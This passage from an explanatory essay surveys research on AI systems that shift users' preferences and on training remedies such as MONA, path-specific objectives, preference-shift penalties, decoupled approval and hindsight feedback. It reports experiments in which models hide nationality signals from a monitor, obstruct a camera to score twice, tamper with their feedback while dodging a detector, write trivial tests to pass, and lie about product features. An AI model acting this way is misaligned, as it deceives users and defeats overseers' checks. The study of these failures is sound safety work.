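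A weighted average makes the choice explicit, but the result still depends on the weights. If the usual Bob's scores get weight $w$ and the conspiracy theorist's get $1-w$, then each exposure is worth $100 - 200w$ and each step of inaction $110w - 100$. Exposure scores higher whenever $w$ is below about 0.65, so equal weights would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew's theory is about people making their own decisions, and Carroll and colleagues add that someone who revised the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

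Their own proposal avoids weights. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\text{policy}) \geq EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score that version $\theta$ gives. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to another passing policy can't raise one version's expected score without lowering another's. This generalises Pettigrew's test of asking people before and after a nudge.

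The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that remaining stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career without comparing the cook's happiness with the teacher's.

Most education and therapy would fail the test, because a single dissenting version of a person is enough to block a policy. A pupil who hates scales could block music lessons, and a gambler who wants to keep gambling could block therapy. The test even counts versions that only the system could bring about. If a feed offered the usual Bob good evidence against conspiracy theories, the conspiracy theorist he might have become could block it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test often permits only inaction, and suggest that designers in that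 position ask whether they should build the system at all.

This caution makes sense for a feed that could change millions of people's politics, but less so for a therapy service, where refusing to act can leave a patient in danger.

### How the change came about

Carroll and colleagues' most important example may be Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired.

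Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would condemn the system that converted Bob would think Diana's trainer was doing its job, although some would call it paternalistic. If they are right to treat the two cases differently, no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can get both right. Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that the model must then have left something out, and reply that designers will find it very hard in practice to include everything relevant.

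The missing consideration seems to be how the change happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences isn't enough, because this measure can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. Designers might limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, which would catch a sudden conversion like Bob's. But a platform could stay under the limit by manipulating people slowly, while a patient's sudden insight in therapy might exceed it. Designers would therefore also need some test of the quality of the change.

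*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same problem for moral judgements that vary over time. It separates legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Two people's choices shifted gradually, perhaps because they were working out their views as they answered. If so, their later answers deserve more weight, but if the variation was random, designers should use methods that tolerate noise. Designers therefore need to know why the answers changed, which a record of the answers may not reveal.

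One source of that knowledge is what people want to want. A gambler may want to bet tonight and also want to be rid of the urge. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express this second preference, because each version of a person scores actions, not the change from one version to another. They suggest adding a way to do so, which would let the usual Bob object to becoming a believer and tired Diana welcome becoming someone who enjoys exercise.

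These second-order preferences can change too. The economist David George replies that people can still use them to judge a change in their ordinary preferences, as long as the two don't change together. The gambler who bets more but still wishes he didn't can criticise the change in himself. If a chatbot persuaded him to be proud of his gambling, he would lose his basis for that criticism, which seems a good reason to treat the chatbot's influence as more serious.

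Judging the process gives a more plausible answer for therapy than the eight objectives do. A patient can agree to the aim, learn what the method involves, object along the way and leave. Even if his therapist changes him a great deal, his approval afterwards counts for more than Bob's because he had a real chance to refuse. Schooling is harder to judge because a young child can't fully agree to become someone she doesn't yet understand. Parents and the public decide for her, and a good school gives her reasons and skills that she can later use to reject what it taught her. A feed that showed Bob only conspiracy theories would make him less able to reject them.

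## Ways to remove the incentive to influence people

Designers often don't know how a change in someone came about, which they need to know to tell whether the change is good or bad. Several research groups have tried to avoid the question by changing the training so that influencing people doesn't increase a system's reward. This goes further than screening out bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried safety data and judge filters, but these left the reward for manipulation in place, and their chatbots learned forms of it that the filters missed.

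### Changing the horizon

Designers can most easily change how far ahead a system optimises. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of this change in their 2024 paper on reward functions that change.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a feed needs 20 posts to turn someone into a keen follower of politics, training that counts only five posts ahead cannot credit the first post with the result.

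A longer horizon can also make influence worth its cost. Changing someone usually means giving up some reward at first, and a system with a short horizon stops counting before it has earned that back. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about this for a simple world in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, every action has a predictable effect, and the person can never change back. Influence becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

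$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{changed}}) - \max_{\pi'} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{original}}) > \epsilon$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward per step over an endless run, scored by the preferences the person has at each step. The first term starts from $s'$, the situation just after the change. The second starts from the initial situation, $s_0$, and uses the best policy $\pi'$ that never changes the person. If a changed person yields more reward per step than an unchanged one, by some positive margin $\epsilon$, changing them eventually produces more total reward.

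The router's campaign against restaurant A, which overtook the nudge on the second trip, is an example. The theorem holds however small the gain. If a system lost 100 points by changing someone and then gained 0.01 per step, it would recover the loss after 10,000 steps. A feed that counts only the points from the next few hours would never include enough steps to recover it.

The third effect favours a longer horizon, because some influence does damage that affects the reward only later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Suppose honest headlines earn a site 10 clicks a day from a reader. Clickbait earns 14 on the first day, but the disappointed reader then clicks only 4 times a day. Clickbait therefore earns more clicks over one day, but fewer over two days (18 against 20) and over a week (38 against 70). According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one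 of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

No single time horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A short horizon helps prevent influence that increases reward slowly, while a long one helps prevent influence that backfires. Designers who don't know which kind of influence their system is capable of can't tell whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

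A short horizon also makes a system worse at anything that takes time, like the piano tutor that let its pupil skip her scales. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. Their name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training counts only the reward for the current action, but that reward has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The reward has two parts. The first, $r^I$, scores the action's immediate result, and the second, $r^A$, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. For example, a music teacher overseeing an automated tutor would give a high $r^A$ to a suggestion that the pupil practise scales. The tutor would therefore make the suggestion, even though it gets no credit for anything the pupil does next year. It can plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the teacher.

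Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, none of which involved human users. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

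The second setting was a loan application. The model had to rewrite the application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then rejected the English applicant. The monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

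In the third setting, an agent on a grid is meant to push one block into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. With a long horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one of the blocks and score twice. With a horizon of one step and good forecasts from the overseer, it did the job as intended. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, which brought it closer to the horizon at which it began obstructing the camera.

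The overseer has to judge plans by how good they look in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what a second, unchanging model decided after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back because the first model had learned to sway the second.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A chatbot trained this way would also have an incentive to make the overseer overrate its advice. The method rules out any strategy too clever for the overseer to recognise, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, whose tricks they think developers can mostly detect and fix.

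### Ignoring reward that comes through changed tastes

Instead of cutting off everything in the future, designers can cut off one route to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The procedure has four steps:

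1. Draw a causal influence diagram and mark the delicate part.
2. Choose a default, such as a trusted policy, and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it.
3. Score each possible action as though the delicate part had developed that way, while letting the action affect everything else.
4. Train the system to maximise this score.

For the router, the delicate part is the driver's destination. Without the nudge, drivers go to restaurant A, which is 35 minutes away, so the router scores every screen as though they were going to A. Putting restaurant B at the top used to raise the reward from −35 to −23, but now the reward stays at −35. The router can still improve its score by finding a faster way to A. As with the reward for time saved, it gets no credit for sending drivers to B when A has closed.

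The nudge no longer raises the score, but it is still allowed. A screen with the nudge and one without it both score −35, so training may produce either. If putting B at the top also happened to make the directions to A clearer and saved a minute, training would favour that layout, and 60% of drivers would end up at B as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent takes the short way and knocks the person into the river. An agent that scores its plans as though the person stays on the path takes the long way. But if it knocks the person in by accident, through a random move, it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful. In a router, it would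 mean giving good directions to B to a driver who had really chosen B. However, the agent also carries on past a person in the water, because its objective only stops it from putting them there on purpose.

They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as something the system was allowed to influence. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training. Accuracy barely fell, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. None of the methods stopped the drift, because readers on this site grow fonder of whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them.

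The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and others try to influence them in many different directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove. A feed with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still radicalise a person if the posts they find most interesting happen to have that effect.

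Designers also need a correct diagram and some way of observing tastes. Beyond a single step, an experiment alone can't measure the score, because nobody can watch a driver respond to the new screen with the tastes they would have had without it. Designers have to simulate that response or make further assumptions. Current-reward-function optimisation and counterfactual rewards, two of the designs for the grid of rocks and diamonds, are special cases of the method and also depend on stability.

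### Penalising shifts in preferences

Designers who also care about side effects can estimate how a recommender would change its users and penalise it for that change. Carroll and colleagues published such a method in 2022. They train a model on records of what a previous recommender showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each person's preferences from these choices and predicts how those preferences would develop under a new recommender. Designers can then simulate the new recommender before real users encounter it.

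Next, they need a standard for judging the changes. Carroll and colleagues use two: the preferences users had at the start, and those they would have developed with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. They add both to the usual objective:

$$\text{score} = r(\text{present tastes}) + r(\text{starting tastes}) + r(\text{tastes after a random feed})$$

Each $r$ measures how much the items a user picked would be worth to someone with those tastes. A recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would do well on the first term and badly on the other two.

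The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

| Tastes used for scoring | Next step only, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
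| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards content they would originally have got nothing from. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to where they began. The penalised recommender had a higher total score, but this is less impressive because it was the only one trained to maximise that score. Even the recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted its users' tastes considerably.

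These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whereas a company would have to use its learned model of them. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on a learned model, its true total was 15.52, almost as high as with direct training. The model was less accurate for evaluation. Although it ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty correctly, it estimated a total of 7.17 for the one without, when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on this estimate could have badly underestimated the harm.

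The method assumes that designers know how people choose between items given their tastes. It also leaves some incentive to influence users, because the first term still rewards changing them. The system gains from influence whenever it adds more to that term than it takes from the other two. And since the penalty applies to any unfamiliar change, it would also penalise a feed that introduced someone to a lifelong hobby.

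### Asking about a different action

The next remedy protects the feedback from tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at every step. The agent carries out one and asks its supervisor to evaluate the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to make the evaluated action more or less likely.

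Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. Its supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent gets feedback on the action it took, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and asks the supervisor to rate a separately drawn action. Tampering then inflates half the ratings, whichever action they concern, so each action gains 5 on average. Working scores 6 and tampering scores 5, so training favours working by 1, the same margin as in the supervisor's uninflated ratings.

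Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to punish tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
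|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval with a one-step horizon. Those agents tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Asking about a separate action then cut tampering from 18% to the level of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, the same change cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid setting it off by moving the blocks a little at a time.

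The mathematical guarantee requires tampering to shift all ratings by the same amount. This condition might hold for a chatbot that puts its user in a good mood, since a cheerful user may rate everything more generously. It fails when influence raises the rating of one particular thing. If a router has made a driver fond of restaurant B, the driver will approve of suggestions to go there, whichever action the router took before asking. Uesato and colleagues say the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and changed tastes seem to be among the clearest cases. Supervisors would also have to judge actions whose results they never see.

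### Waiting until the consequences are known

Users of the booking chatbot gave good ratings because they hadn't yet arrived at the hotel. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate collecting the rating later. After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model playing the user makes a decision, a second step simulates what happens, and an evaluator then compares the conversations. The simulated outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate. As long as the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making the options sound better than they are.

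In the main test, a shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products meet it. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked when it was trained on immediate ratings. When trained on ratings given after the outcome, it admitted when no product was suitable.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots using only feedback from language models, then tested them on 200 people, who chose what to ask and received replies written in advance. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase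 counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1, people averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because real people used the results and were much better off. It also shows that immediate ratings can be a poor guide, since a company that chose the chatbot with the higher rating, 3.74 rather than 3.69, would have released the worse one. Flattery fell only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667 on a standard sycophancy test where lower is better.

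Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, object to feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones. Their loan experiment showed how a model can earn approval by steering whoever produces the outcome. The two groups had different problems in mind. Late feedback is probably the better choice when a shopper asks one question and then finds out whether the television is 8K, because there is little room for a scheme over many steps. But when an agent works for weeks on something its overseer barely understands, the outcome may look good because the agent arranged for it to.

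Delaying feedback doesn't help if the system has changed a user's tastes, because the user would still approve when the survey arrived. The company could ask an outsider who had seen the outcome without living through it, but then the outsider's preferences would count instead of the user's.

### Leaving ratings and engagement out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to avoid rewarding a system for what its users click on, rate highly or come back for. Developers can instead train a chatbot on the judgements of paid raters, written principles and automated checks, such as whether code runs. A plain route finder already works in a similar way, since its score doesn't depend on whether the driver enjoyed the trip or opens the app again.

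A company that discarded user feedback would lose information that it can hardly get elsewhere. Paid raters don't know whether a recipe worked or whether a letter to a landlord got the deposit back. The thumbs ratings that Anthropic studied fell well below average when people regretted what they had done, so discarding ratings would also mean losing some warnings of harm. A feed would lose more, because without clicks or viewing time it would have to rely on the topics and accounts that people say they want, and many people don't know what they would enjoy until they see it.

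The remedy is also incomplete. Outside raters, like users, tend to favour agreement and overlook mistakes. A company can also reintroduce engagement as a target without noticing if it chooses between finished versions by how many users return, as employees say OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It could still collect ratings to look for problems, provided nobody then chose the version with the best ratings.

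### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What designers must know about people | What it costs | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | How long it takes for influence to pay | Slow benefits, and warning of slow harm | Common in deployed feeds |
| Short-sighted training with approval | What an overseer expects will help them | Good strategies the overseer can't foresee | Language models and a grid, without users |
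| Path-specific objective | How their tastes would develop by default | Credit for useful changes | Simulation |
| Preference-shift penalty | How they choose and how their tastes respond | About 30% of engagement in one test | Simulation |
| Decoupled approval | That influence shifts all their ratings equally | About 7% of reward in one test, and a lot of feedback | Simulation |
| Hindsight feedback | What happens after they decide | Simulating outcomes or waiting for them | Simulated training, then 200 people |
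| No ratings or engagement | Nothing about current users | Knowledge of what individuals want | Plain route finders |

The papers proposing MONA, path-specific objectives, preference-shift penalties, decoupled approval and hindsight feedback report experiments, not deployments. The costs of these methods in real products could be quite different, particularly where a program provided the experiment's feedback for free.

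Some of the remedies would work well together. A shopping assistant, for example, could combine late feedback about products with a path-specific score that ignores any change in what the customer wants. A shorter horizon would not help with the therapy chatbot that encouraged its gullible users' habits, because it got its good ratings within a turn or two. Leaving those ratings out of the reward would remove the direct gain from encouraging the habits, but the company would then need clinicians to judge the advice.

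Gradual changes in taste are the hardest to deal with. The two remedies aimed at them need an estimate of how each person's preferences would develop with and without the system. A company that could estimate this accurately would also know which posts change people most. It could use that knowledge to protect its users or to sell to them, depending on the objective it gave the system.
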